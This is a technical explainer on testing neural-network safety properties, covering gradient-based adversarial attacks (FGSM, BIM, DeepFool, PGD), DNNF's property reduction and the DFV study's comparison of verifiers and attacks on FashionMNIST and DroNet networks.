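At x = 0.5, f rises to the right, so FGSM moves left. With ε = 0.5 it reaches x = 0, where f is 0.5, which is further from a violation than where it started. A smaller ε would also fail, because f is positive everywhere to the left of x = 0.5. The slope at the starting point does not show that f starts falling again at x = 0.6.

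### BIM: many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended FGSM by repeating it with a smaller step and a fresh gradient each time. This is the basic iterative method, or BIM:

x₀ = c,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) ).

The starting input is c, t counts the steps, and α is the step size. Clip moves any number outside the range from c − ε to c + ε to the nearest end of that range, and does the same for the range of valid pixel values. In their experiments, pixels ranged from 0 to 255 and α was 1. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 for ε = 16. That is enough steps to move a pixel from c to the edge of the region.

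Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM and BIM on Inception v3, a large image classifier, with 50,000 photographs. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest ε they tried. When ε was below 48, BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM, with less visible changes. They note that neither method guarantees a misclassification.

On f, BIM with α = 0.1 first moves from 0.5 to 0.4. The input to the first ReLU is zero there, and software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0. This gives f a slope of −1, so BIM moves back to 0.5 and keeps alternating between these two points. The lowest value of f it reaches is 0.1. No other α would help, because a step from 0.5 always goes left and BIM never gets further right than 0.5 afterwards.

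### DeepFool: a step to the estimated boundary

FGSM and BIM need a step size, while DeepFool calculates one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed it to find the smallest change that alters the predicted class. For two classes separated by the sign of a score f, the step is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − f(xₜ) / ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² · ∇f(xₜ),

where ∇f is the gradient of the score and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. DeepFool treats f as linear around the current point and goes straight to the place where that linear function is zero. If f really is linear, one step reaches the boundary between the classes by the shortest route. Otherwise DeepFool repeats the calculation from the new point until the class changes. Since the steps tend to end on the boundary and not beyond it, the method finally multiplies the total change by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. This factor is the overshoot.

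With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the gap between the current class's score and the score of each other class. It divides each gap by the length of that gap's gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary with that class, then steps towards the nearest boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a version for limits on the change to each pixel, which divides by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries and moves every pixel by the same amount.

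DeepFool's two-class version is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero, so it can cycle in the same way. At x = 0.5, f is 0.2 with slope 1, so the line through that point reaches zero at 0.3. At 0.3, f is again 0.2 but the slope is −1, so the new line reaches zero at 0.5. DeepFool alternates between these two points and never applies its 2% overshoot. Applying the overshoot at every step would only shift the cycle to about 0.296 and 0.504.

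All three attacks fail because of where they start. From x = 0.7 each of them succeeds:

| Attack | Points visited from x = 0.5 | Points visited from x = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 1, a violation (after clipping from 1.2) |
| BIM, α = 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, … | 0.8, then 0.9, a violation |
| DeepFool | 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, … | 0.9, a violation |

Clipping matters for FGSM because 1.2 lies outside the region and can't count as a violation. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), users of CleverHans, the attack library that Shriver and colleagues used, can choose whether FGSM clips its results to the valid input range.

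DeepFool's aim also suits falsification less well than the other attacks' aims do. A falsifier may return any violation in the region, however far it is from the starting point, but it can't use one just outside the region. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues judged their method by how small its changes were. On one MNIST network, DeepFool's changes were on average a fifth the size of FGSM's and took 110 milliseconds to compute, compared with 20 for FGSM. These results make DeepFool a good way to estimate how close an image is to the boundary, but they don't show how often it finds a violation in a fixed region. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did observe, though, that on some datasets FGSM leaves some images correctly classified even with a very large ε, as it does for f.

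### PGD: random starts and restarts

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent, or PGD, from many random starting points:

x₀ random in X,  xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) ).

X is the input region, and Π replaces a point outside X with the nearest point inside it. If X is a box, meaning each input value has its own lower and upper limit, Π clips each value to its limits. In that case, PGD takes the same steps as BIM and differs only in where it starts.

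If PGD takes small steps on f, its success depends only on where it starts. From any start below 0.6, it descends to the local minimum at 0.4 and stays close to it. Only a start above 0.6 leads to the violations. A uniformly random start has a 40% chance of being above 0.6, so k independent restarts all miss with probability 0.6ᵏ, which is about 8% for five restarts and 0.6% for ten.

The gradient contributes a lot to this. Violations take up only a tenth of the region, so ten random inputs without gradient steps would all miss them about 35% of the time. With gradient steps, starting points in 40% of the region lead to a violation.

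The chance that k restarts all fail to find a violation is (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of starting points from which PGD reaches one. For a real network, nobody knows p in advance. If p is one in a thousand, a thousand restarts all fail about 37% of the time.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that other attacks based only on gradients would not find much higher losses, though they accepted that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. If this pattern holds for a safety property, later PGD runs will almost always succeed or fail as the first did, so restarts add little.

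The function f doesn't follow the pattern, since its runs end either at 0.4, where f is 0.1, or at 1, where f is −0.1. The experiments also covered only small neighbourhoods of real images, so they are weak evidence about properties whose region is every possible image. Runs have much more room to end in different places in such a region, so restarts probably matter more. Shriver and colleagues suspect that restarts explain much of PGD's success on one of their own benchmarks, which included properties of this kind.

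### Building a classifier whose mistakes are violations

All four attacks need a classifier, and many safety properties don't concern one. DroNet, the drone-steering network, takes a greyscale image of 200 × 200 pixels and outputs a collision probability P and a steering angle S in degrees. A sensible property for it is that the drone shouldn't turn sharply when the way ahead is clear:

for every image x in [0, 1]⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰: if P ≤ 0.1, then −5 ≤ S ≤ 5.

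A general safety property doesn't specify a right class, so an attack has no loss to increase. Shriver and colleagues solve this with property reduction, which adds layers to the network to turn it into a two-class classifier. The original property holds exactly when this classifier always predicts the first class. Their tool, DNNF, builds the classifier automatically and then runs the attacks on it.

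DNNF begins by negating the property. For DroNet the negation is "P ≤ 0.1, and S < −5 or S > 5". DNNF then puts the negation into disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made up of simple constraints joined by "and":

(P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5) or (P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5).

Each alternative, or disjunct, is one way to violate the property. Here, the two disjuncts are sharp turns in opposite directions. DNNF builds a separate network for each disjunct, so this property becomes two problems. A violation of either violates the original property.

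Every constraint must be linear, and DNNF writes each one as a · v ≤ b, where v lists the network's outputs followed by its inputs, a holds the coefficients and b is a number. For P ≤ 0.1, the coefficient of P is 1, all the others are 0, and b is 0.1. A property may also relate inputs to outputs, so DNNF passes a copy of the input around the network and appends it to the output.

The construction only handles ≤, so a strict inequality such as S < −5 needs an adjustment. DNNF replaces −5 with the largest number below it that the computer can represent, about −5.0000005 in single precision. Such a number exists because computer arithmetic has gaps between neighbouring numbers, whereas there is no largest real number below −5. Without the adjustment, an angle of exactly −5 would count as a violation although the property allows it.

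DNNF then adds layers at both ends of the network. The prefix is a single linear layer in front of it, which turns a point z of the unit cube [0, 1]ⁿ into an input in the required range:

xᵢ = lbᵢ + (ubᵢ − lbᵢ) · zᵢ,

where lbᵢ and ubᵢ are the lower and upper limits of input i. DroNet's pixels already run from 0 to 1, so its prefix changes nothing. The prefix does more for the ACAS Xu networks. In one property that Shriver and colleagues supply with their software, the first input runs from 0.6 to 0.68 and the second from −0.5 to 0.5. A step of 0.1 in z then moves the first input by 0.008 and the second by 0.1, which is a tenth of the range in both cases.

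The suffix has two layers and sits at the end. Its first layer has one ReLU neuron per constraint, with the value ReLU(a · v − b). This is the excess of the constraint, the amount by which it fails, and it is zero if the constraint holds. The second layer has two outputs. One is the sum s of all the excesses and the other is always 0. For the first DroNet problem, leaving out the tiny adjustment to −5,

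s = ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(S + 5).

These are its values for four possible outputs of DroNet:

| P | S | ReLU(P − 0.1) | ReLU(S + 5) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 | 0.2 | 7 | 7.2 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.30 | −8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row breaks the property, and it is the only row where s falls to 0. An output with P = 0.05 and S = 8 also breaks the property, but this network gives it an s of 13. The second network, built for turns in the other direction, gives it an s of 0.

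For every problem, the reduced property is that the first output is greater than the second for all z in [0, 1]ⁿ, which means that s is always above 0. Since s can't be negative, a violation is always a tie between the two outputs, so the software must count ties as violations. A program that resolved ties in favour of the first class would never report a violation.

In a sample run that Shriver and colleagues publish with DNNF, PGD found a violation of this DroNet property in 0.69 seconds, or 2.3 seconds including preparation. The printed property is written in different units, with a collision output of at most −2.197 and steering within 0.0873 of zero. The limits are the same, since −2.197 is the log-odds of a probability of 0.1, ln(0.1/0.9), and 0.0873 radians is 5 degrees.

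### Why the reduced problems are equivalent to the original

Shriver and colleagues prove that a network satisfies a property if and only if every network in the reduced set satisfies its own reduced property.

Suppose some input x violates the original property. Then x and its output meet all the constraints of at least one disjunct, so every excess in that disjunct's network is zero and s = 0. Since x lies within the limits, each zᵢ = (xᵢ − lbᵢ)/(ubᵢ − lbᵢ) is between 0 and 1, so the prefix can produce x from z. This z therefore violates the reduced property.

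Suppose some z gives s ≤ 0. No excess can be negative, so every excess must be zero. The input x that the prefix makes from z then meets every constraint of the disjunct and so violates the original property. DNNF can therefore turn any violation an attack finds into a violation of the original property by passing it through the prefix.

The construction is exact, so a verifier that proves every reduced problem has also proved the original property.

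The number of problems depends on how the property is phrased. The ACAS Xu property above requires that the first of the network's five advisories never have the highest score. The property fails if that score is at least as high as each of the other four, so its negation is one disjunct with four constraints, and DNNF has one network to attack. Local robustness with ten classes fails if any of the nine wrong classes scores at least as high as the right one, so its negation has nine disjuncts with one constraint each. This gives an attack nine problems to try, and success on any one of them shows that the property fails.

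Verifiers benefit from the same construction, since each accepts only certain kinds of property. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) gives the example of a clothing classifier that, if it classifies an image as a coat, must not score pullover below sneaker. Checking this property with Neurify requires writing code and recompiling the tool, and another verifier, MIPVerify, can't express it. The DNNV toolkit rewrites such properties before verification and simplifies networks that a verifier can't read, which together raised the verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%.

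Some verifiers accept only limits on output values. DNNV's *Property Reduction* explains that, for these verifiers, the toolkit builds the same network and has them check whether its first output is always above 0. A verifier and an attack can therefore work on the same property even if neither supports it directly. The reduction makes the verifier's task slightly harder, because each constraint adds a ReLU neuron that may be unstable.

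### Which constraints guide the attack

The equivalence concerns only which violations exist. How easily an attack finds them depends on the gradient of s, which is the sum of the gradients of a · v over all constraints that are not yet met. A constraint that is met contributes no gradient, because its ReLU is off and its excess is zero.

For the output P = 0.30 and S = 2, both DroNet constraints fail, so the gradient combines lowering P with lowering S. For P = 0.05 and S = 2, the first constraint holds, so the gradient only lowers S. This may push P back above 0.1, because the gradient has no term for P until the first constraint fails again. An attack can go back and forth, satisfying one constraint while breaking the other.

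The same difficulty arises, with more constraints, for the property from the study by Toledo and colleagues that sneakers must score closer to sandals than to shirts. When sneaker has the highest score, this means that sandal scores higher than shirt. A violation is therefore an image on which sneaker scores higher than the nine other classes and sandal scores no higher than shirt, which makes ten constraints. From a random image, the attack mostly has to raise the sneaker score. Once sneaker has the highest score, the nine constraints on its score contribute no gradient. The attack then follows only the sandal and shirt scores, so its next step can easily raise another class above sneaker.

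For the simple property of f, the reduction does not change the search. The negation is f(x) ≤ 0, the prefix leaves x unchanged, and s = ReLU(f(x)). Because s has the same slope as f wherever f is positive, the attacks visit the same points as before and fail from x = 0.5 for the same reason.

Because s adds quantities of different kinds, changing their units can change the search direction even though the violations stay the same. Suppose brightening one pixel raises P by 0.001 and lowers S by 0.02 degrees, and both constraints currently fail. Then s falls by 0.019, so a signed step brightens the pixel. If the property gives the angle in radians, the same change lowers S by only 0.00035, so s rises by 0.00065 and the step darkens the pixel.

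Large values of s can even stop an attack. Cross-entropy on the outputs s and 0 is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its gradient is the gradient of s multiplied by −1/(1 + eˢ). At s = 7.2 this factor has a size of about 0.0007, which doesn't affect a signed step because the step ignores size. But software that computes the factor as a probability minus 1 in single precision rounds it to zero once s is above roughly 17, and the attack then stops moving. A steering angle of 20 degrees gives an s of at least 25, while the same angle in radians gives a steering excess of about 0.4. DeepFool uses the scores directly, so it avoids this problem.

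The reduction also changes the meaning of the attacks' settings ε and α, which now refer to the unit cube. An attack that starts at the centre of the cube needs ε = 0.5 to be able to reach every point. With ε = 0.3, an attack on f could only visit inputs from 0.2 to 0.8, where there are no violations. With 784 inputs, the box for ε = 0.3 holds less than 10⁻¹⁷⁰ of the cube's volume.

Shriver and colleagues ran the attacks with the default settings in CleverHans, apart from a few changes that the reduced network required, such as setting DeepFool to consider two candidate classes. When DeepFool found no violations on the larger of two driving networks, they suspected that the default settings were the cause. Tuning the attacks might therefore have found more violations. Anyone repeating the experiment with version 0.1.7 of DNNF would have to take DeepFool from a different library, Foolbox,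 because this version no longer lists it among the CleverHans attacks.

### How many properties the reduction covers

Shriver and colleagues checked their method against 17 existing benchmarks from papers on verification and from the first VNN-COMP. The algorithm could express every property in 16 of them. DNNF, the program, fully covered 13, because it only accepts input regions that are boxes or unions of boxes. These are the four that it did not fully cover:

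| Benchmark | Properties | Covered by DNNF | What the others require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify's driving network | 200 | 50 | Limits on the total change to an image, or changes in brightness or contrast |
| Planet's MNIST network | 7 | 6 | A limit on how much the noise differs between neighbouring pixels |
| ImageStars, large photographs | 6 | 0 | Inputs on a line between an image and an adversarial example |
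| Adaptive cruise control | 2 | 0 | A statement about behaviour over time |

The cruise-control properties are the only ones the algorithm itself can't handle. For the other three benchmarks, it can use the smallest box that contains the region as the prefix and put the remaining input constraints in the suffix. The attack would then have to satisfy those constraints as well as the output constraints, and could spend part of its time on inputs outside the region. Shriver and colleagues limited DNNF to boxes to keep the program simple.

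The method also handles properties about two networks, such as the requirement that a compressed copy's outputs stay within a fixed distance of the original's. DNNF joins the two into one network with both sets of outputs and then proceeds as usual.

The reduction was less necessary for the benchmarks of the time than these coverage figures make it look. Of the about 6,600 properties in the 17 benchmarks, more than nine in ten are local robustness properties on boxes, which attacks could test without any reduction. Shriver and colleagues remark on how little variety there was. The reduction matters most for the other properties, especially those whose region is the entire input space. The survey found only four of these, all for Planet's MNIST network, so Shriver and colleagues wrote new ones for MNIST and DroNet.

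## What happened when three verifiers and four attacks ran on the same properties?

In 2021, four researchers at the University of Virginia ran Neurify, nnenum, VeriNet and the four attacks on the same twenty properties of one small network. Their paper, *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, introduces distribution-based falsification and verification (DFV), which restricts the search to inputs that resemble the training data. The researchers ran every tool with and without DFV to see whether it makes counterexamples more realistic, not to rank the tools. The appendix gives the counts needed to compare them.

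They chose these attacks because the attacks had found the most violations in an earlier study with DNNF. They chose the verifiers because all three had done well in recent benchmarks and could return counterexamples. The results are for versions of these tools from 2021 or earlier.

### The network and its twenty properties

The network classifies images from FashionMNIST, which contains 28 × 28 pixel greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Toledo and colleagues based it on the small MNIST network that Wang and colleagues used to test Neurify, but don't give its layer sizes. The smallest of Wang and colleagues' fully connected MNIST networks had 48 ReLUs, so this one probably has about as many.

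The properties require similar clothes to get similar scores. Ten of them, type A, apply only to images that the network assigns to a particular class. For shirts, the property is

for all x ∈ [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴: if argmax N(x) = shirt, then |N(x)_shirt − N(x)_boot| > |N(x)_shirt − N(x)_pullover|.

Whenever the network classifies an image as a shirt, the shirt score must be closer to the pullover score than to the ankle boot score.

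The other ten properties, type B, have no condition on the class. Five of them are type A properties with the condition removed. These are logically stronger than the type A versions, although Toledo and colleagues call type B weaker. The inequality must hold for every image, so any image that violates the type A version also violates the type B version.

Type B violations should also be easier to find, because an attack doesn't have to keep a particular class's score highest. For the shirt property without its condition, the attack only has to find an image whose shirt score is at least as close to the boot score as to the pullover score. Swapping the boot and pullover scores turns any output that satisfies the inequality into one that violates it, and ordinary training doesn't make a network avoid such outputs on visual noise. Toledo and colleagues therefore expected that no verifier would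 prove a type B property on the network alone, and that proofs of type A were unlikely, so the experiment mainly tested how well the tools find violations.

### What the 100 runs are

Each tool ran five times on each of the twenty properties, for 100 runs per tool. Each run could use one core of a 2.20 GHz Intel Xeon Silver 4214 processor for up to one hour, with no limit on its use of the machine's 512 GB of memory. The attacks ran through DNNF with the same settings as in the earlier study. The verifiers ran through DNNV, which Shriver and colleagues say supports 13 verifiers. The paper doesn't list the verifiers' options, so it is unclear whether nnenum's built-in attack was on.

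The 100 tests aren't independent, because each property was run five times to average out random variation. A tool that reliably finds a violation of one property gets five sat results from it.

FGSM, BIM and DeepFool involve no randomness, so if all five runs on a property start from the same input, each attack's total should be a multiple of five. None of the three totals on the network alone is, so something must have differed between repetitions, most likely the starting input.

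### Results on the network alone

These are the counts from the appendix to *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* for the runs without DFV:

| Tool | sat | unknown | timeout | error | unsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepFool | 74 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BIM | 73 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM | 71 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 61 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 0 |
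| Neurify | 59 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| VeriNet | 49 | 0 | 51 | 0 | 0 |

Every attack found violations in more runs than any verifier did. Even FGSM, which takes a single step, was ten runs ahead of nnenum.

Neurify and VeriNet ran out of time, but nnenum never did. It found a violation in every run except 39, which ended in errors. Toledo and colleagues report that it stopped with a floating point error on many properties. A software fault therefore limited how many violations nnenum found, and a longer time limit would not have helped.

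The table doesn't separate the two types of property, so we can't tell which violations VeriNet found. Its 49 sat results could come entirely from the 50 runs on type B, where violations are easier to find, but many other breakdowns would give the same total.

The attacks were also much faster. With or without DFV, each attack took under 1.5 seconds per violation for three quarters of the violations it found. The slowest verifier took up to 1,444.5 seconds (about 24 minutes) per violation for three quarters of its own. These times cover only runs that found a violation, so they exclude the runs in which Neurify and VeriNet used the whole hour.

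### How DFV changes the problem

Nobody trained the network to handle visual noise, so a violation on a noise image may not be worth fixing. DFV restricts verification to images that a generative model can produce.

The first step is to train such a model on the same data as the network. For the clothing images, Toledo and colleagues used a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and its decoder network turns z back into an image. Training makes the decoded images resemble the originals and pushes the values of z towards a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder can then turn a new z drawn from that distribution into an image that was not in the training data.

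DFV keeps only the decoder, M, and places it in front of the network N. The combined network takes z as its input and computes N(M(z)). The property becomes

for all z ∈ [−c, c]ᵈ: if M(z) ∈ X, then N(M(z)) ∈ Y,

where d is the number of entries in z and c is the radius of the search, in standard deviations. A ball around the origin would fit the normal distribution better than a cube, but existing tools can't handle its curved boundary, so DFV uses the smallest cube that contains the ball.

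Finally, a verifier or an attack runs on the new problem. If it finds a z that breaks the property, DFV passes z through the decoder and returns the resulting image.

The main experiment used d = 2 and c = 3, so each tool searched a square with sides of length 6 instead of a cube with 784 dimensions. This square contains about 99.5% of the probability in a two-dimensional standard normal distribution. However, a decoder with two inputs may be unable to produce many real clothing images, so the square may cover less than 99.5% of them.

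The function f from the earlier sections shows how this can change the result. Its property "f(x) is above 0" fails only from x = 0.9 onwards. Suppose the training data lie mostly between 0 and 0.8, and the decoder has learned M(z) = 0.4 + 0.13z. With c = 3, the decoder can only produce inputs from 0.01 to 0.79. The smallest value of f on that range is 0.1, so a verifier using DFV can correctly return unsat. If 0.95 is a realistic input, the proof doesn't cover it.

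The clothing decoder only produces pixel values between 0 and 1, so all its images belong to the original region. Any violation found with DFV (a sat result) is therefore also a violation of the property on the network alone. An unsat result with DFV, however, does not prove that the property holds on the network alone.

DFV also makes the network larger. Toledo and colleagues kept the decoder small enough for all seven tools, with one hidden layer of 24 neurons. Decoders usually end in a sigmoid, a smooth curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, but VeriNet was the only one of the three verifiers that supported anything other than ReLUs. They therefore replaced the sigmoid with

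ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.5 − 0.25v)),

where v is the value for one pixel before squeezing. The result is 0 when v is below −2, 1 when v is above 2, and a straight line in between. This takes two ReLUs per pixel, or 1,568 for the whole image. With the hidden layer, the decoder adds 1,592 ReLUs in front of a classifier that probably has about 48.

### Results with DFV

| Tool | sat | unknown | timeout | error | unsat |
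|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 71 | 0 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 64 | 25 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepFool | 56 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BIM | 53 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM | 48 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurify | 7 | 0 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| VeriNet | 2 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0 |

Neurify's sat results fell from 59 to 7 and VeriNet's from 49 to 2, while nnenum's rose from 61 to 64, putting it ahead of every attack except PGD. The ranking of the verifiers and attacks therefore depends on which version of the problem they run on.

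Toledo and colleagues had expected fewer sat results, because DFV removes most of the input space and the violations in it. This can explain the drop for the attacks, which lost between 14 and 23 sat results each. FGSM lost the most, perhaps because its single step can combine small changes to 784 pixels when it attacks the network alone, but can change only two numbers with DFV.

PGD found violations in 71 runs on the same problems and nnenum found them in 64, so having fewer violations to find can't explain what happened to Neurify and VeriNet. Toledo and colleagues don't offer a separate explanation for these two tools.

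The decoder's ReLUs are a plausible cause. The square covers almost everything the decoder can draw, so many pixels can be anywhere from black to white and their ReLUs are unstable. Neurify and VeriNet approximate unstable ReLUs and split on them one at a time. The approximation errors from the decoder add up before they reach the classifier, and there may be far too many unstable ReLUs to split within an hour. Neurify also timed out more often on larger networks in Wang and colleagues' tests.

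nnenum should cope better because its exact method cuts the input set itself, which is now only two-dimensional. The 24 hidden neurons correspond to at most 24 lines across the square, and 24 lines divide a square into at most 301 pieces. Within each piece, the pixel ReLUs add at most 1,568 more lines, which make at most about 1.2 million smaller pieces. That is still a lot, but it is a tiny number compared with the 2¹⁵⁹² on-off combinations of the same neurons. Many of the lines will also miss a given piece altogether.

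This explanation is conjecture, and it fits VeriNet less well than Neurify. Henriksen and Lomuscio had already run VeriNet on a far larger network, though it proved properties there only for very small pixel changes. VeriNet's gradient search should also find some of the violations that PGD found. But it starts only from the solver's candidates, and a pixel that has reached 0 or 1 in the decoder has zero gradient, so the search may get little guidance from some of those points.

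nnenum's errors fell from 39 to 11, which is probably why its sat count rose. Toledo and colleagues suspect that DFV steers nnenum away from the inputs that make it crash. Another possibility is that its linear programs, which now describe sets with two input dimensions, are easier to solve accurately. They planned to report the problem to nnenum's developers, who would be better placed to find the cause.

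### Whether nnenum proved anything

The appendix lists the 25 nnenum runs under "unknown", and its unsat column contains only zeros. But in the paper, Toledo and colleagues write that nnenum proved 25 problems with DFV, and they present this as a promising use of the method. *ASE21 DFV Appendix*, the copy of the appendix on Toledo's website, has the same numbers as the paper's appendix. The benchmark has only twenty problems, so "25 problems" must mean 25 runs. With five runs per property, these cover at least five properties.

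Two facts suggest that the runs were proofs. First, the exact method that Bak and colleagues published for nnenum has no step that returns unknown. Second, the other counts are consistent with this. If five properties hold for every image in the square, only the 75 runs on the other fifteen can end in sat. nnenum's 64 sat results and 11 errors add up to exactly 75, and no attack has more than 75 sat results.

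Neither reason is conclusive. The version of nnenum in the experiment may have been able to return unknown in a way the published algorithm does not, and the counts would look the same if the tools had failed on five difficult properties. None of the seven tools proved anything in this experiment if the table is right, but if the text is right, nnenum proved at least five properties, though only for images this decoder can produce. Both the paper and the appendix report no proofs on the network alone.

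### Whether the counterexamples are realistic

The study's main finding is that most of the counterexamples produced with DFV bear some resemblance to clothing, such as boots, trousers and sandals. Without DFV, the attacks produced images that look like random noise, and the verifiers produced images with larger blocks of similar pixels but no recognisable shape.

To measure this, Toledo and colleagues trained a larger VAE, with 100 latent dimensions, on the same clothing images. They passed each counterexample through it 100 times, with a different z sampled from the encoder's output distribution each time. They compared the outputs with the original using SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity that equals 1 for identical images, and called the average the mean reconstruction similarity. A VAE reconstructs images well if they resemble its training data but reconstructs noise badly,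 so a low score suggests that an image is unlike real clothing.

The median score was below 0.1 without DFV and above 0.6 with it, and the difference was statistically significant for every tool. This is good evidence that DFV moves counterexamples away from noise, but weaker evidence that they are realistic, because the score favours images that a VAE can easily draw. The counterexamples with DFV tended to score higher than the median real image in the test set. Toledo and colleagues take this as a sign that the counterexamples come from the data distribution, but a blurry image from one VAE may just be easy for another VAE to copy. They acknowledge that both the measure and their own visual judgement could mislead, and propose user studies.

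They repeated the comparison on DroNet, the drone-steering network, with ten properties that limit the steering angle when the collision probability is in a given range. They used only PGD, because the verifiers could not handle networks and generative models of this size. Each run had two cores and a one-hour limit.

| Version of the problem | Violations in 50 runs | Properties violated, out of 10 | Median time to find a violation |
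|---|---|---|---|
| DroNet alone | 50 | 10 | 321 seconds |
| With a VAE decoder | 28 | 6 | 146 seconds |
| With a GAN generator | 9 | 2 | 259 seconds |

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The GAN's counterexamples had sharper lines than the VAE's but fewer recognisable road features. Counterexamples scored at most 0.11 for similarity without DFV and at least 0.42 with it. The differences in time were not statistically significant.

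### How much depends on the decoder

The DroNet results show that the number of violations depends on the generative model. Toledo and colleagues examined this more closely on the clothing network, using PGD with a five-minute limit. They trained 90 decoders with between 1 and 32 latent dimensions, one to four hidden layers, and 16 to 256 neurons per layer. PGD found between 866 and 1,306 violations in the 1,500 runs for each number of latent dimensions. Among the decoders with eight latent dimensions, those with more hidden layers gave fewer violations but higher similarity scores, with a median of 0.58 for one layer and 0.79 for four.

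They then varied the radius for one decoder with eight latent dimensions and two hidden layers of 256 neurons. At a radius of 0.25, PGD found violations in 25 of 100 runs. At 1.25, it found them in 95 runs, compared with 71 for the small decoder in the main experiment and 85 for the network alone. The median similarity score at that radius was 0.68, so these counterexamples were not noise either.

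Each property was run five times, so the 95 violations must cover at least 19 of the twenty properties. A violation found with DFV is also a violation on the network alone, so at least 19 of the original properties are false. The verifiers therefore had at most one true property to prove, and the absence of unsat results in the first table is almost no evidence of how well they can prove true properties.

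By the same count, nnenum's claimed proofs, if valid, would cover at least five properties, and at least four of those have violations among the larger decoder's images. A proof with the small decoder would then mostly reflect how few kinds of image that decoder can generate.

It also weakens one of the paper's arguments. For some properties, including the one about shirts and another about coats, the tools found violations on the network alone but none with the small decoder. Toledo and colleagues argue that these violations are probably invalid because they lie outside the data distribution. But with the larger decoder, the tools found violations of at least one of these two properties. For the property about dresses, the tools found violations only when they used DFV. Those violations were also in the original region, and Toledo and colleagues suggest that the tools could find them with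 DFV because they had a much smaller space to search.

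## What can be inferred from an unknown or a timeout?

At least 19 of the 20 clothing properties are false, so at most five of each tool's 100 runs on the network alone involved a true property. Neurify timed out in 40 runs, so it missed a violation in at least 35 of them. Likewise, at least 46 of VeriNet's 51 timeouts and at least 24 of FGSM's 29 unknowns were missed violations.

We can infer this only because PGD found the violations in a separate experiment with a larger decoder. Without such outside evidence, a property that returns unknown or times out could be true or false. The counts for the seven tools limit how many violations each tool can have missed, but they show very little about whether the tools missed the same ones.

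### The label depends on how researchers run the tool

Shriver and colleagues recorded a failed attack as unknown if it ran once and as timeout if it kept restarting until the time limit, as PGD did. Toledo and colleagues don't mention this rule in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, but the counts in the appendix fit it. With and without DFV, all 225 failed runs of FGSM, BIM and DeepFool ended in unknown, and all 44 failed runs of PGD ended in timeout.

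Whether a failed attack is labelled unknown or timeout therefore depends on the experimenters' settings, not on the property. DNNF's *Basic Usage* documentation page lists an option for the number of random starts, with a default of −1 that presumably means no limit. If a user sets it to 10, a failed PGD run can stop by itself after ten starts, and the natural label is unknown.

The rule also gives PGD far more time than the other attacks. PGD found 12 more violations than BIM on the network alone, possibly because of its restarts. Based on the times Toledo and colleagues report, up to 21 of PGD's violations took longer than 1.5 seconds. All 12 extra violations could be among those 21, or PGD could have found most of them from its first random start. Giving BIM the same hour would not settle this, because BIM would only repeat the same attempt.

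A verifier can also return unknown for several reasons. According to SLEBOK, an online catalogue of software language tools, DNNV returns unknown when an incomplete verifier could not prove the property. But Neurify and VeriNet, which are complete in theory, can also stop without an answer, for instance when they reach the limits of numerical precision.

Some unknowns come from proofs that the verifier nearly finished. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct rule for a property that can fail in several ways. The verifier should return sat if it finds any violation, and unsat only if it has ruled out every kind. Otherwise, it should return unknown. For a classifier with ten classes, a verifier could therefore rule out eight of the nine wrong classes and still return unknown.

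The table lists the main causes and what would help in each case.

| What happened | Usual label | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An attack made its only attempt and failed | unknown | Another starting point or another attack |
| An attack restarted until the limit | timeout | More time, if a violation exists and the attack can reach it |
| A verifier's bounds were too loose and it had no further step | unknown | A verifier that splits |
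| Numerical precision ran out after splitting | unknown | More precise arithmetic |
| A verifier still had cases to check at the limit | timeout | More time, though possibly years |
| The list of waiting cases filled the memory | error | More memory |
| The network contains a layer the tool can't process | error | Another tool, or a rewritten network |
| The tool reported a violation that failed a check | depends on the software | A correction to the tool |

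Available memory can also change the label. Shriver and colleagues limited each job to 64 GB of memory, while Toledo and colleagues set no limit. A verifier that stores many waiting cases could run out of memory with the limit and run out of time without it.

File formats also cause errors. The DNNV paper (Shriver et al., 2021) lists nnenum and VeriNet as accepting only part of ONNX, the common file format for networks.

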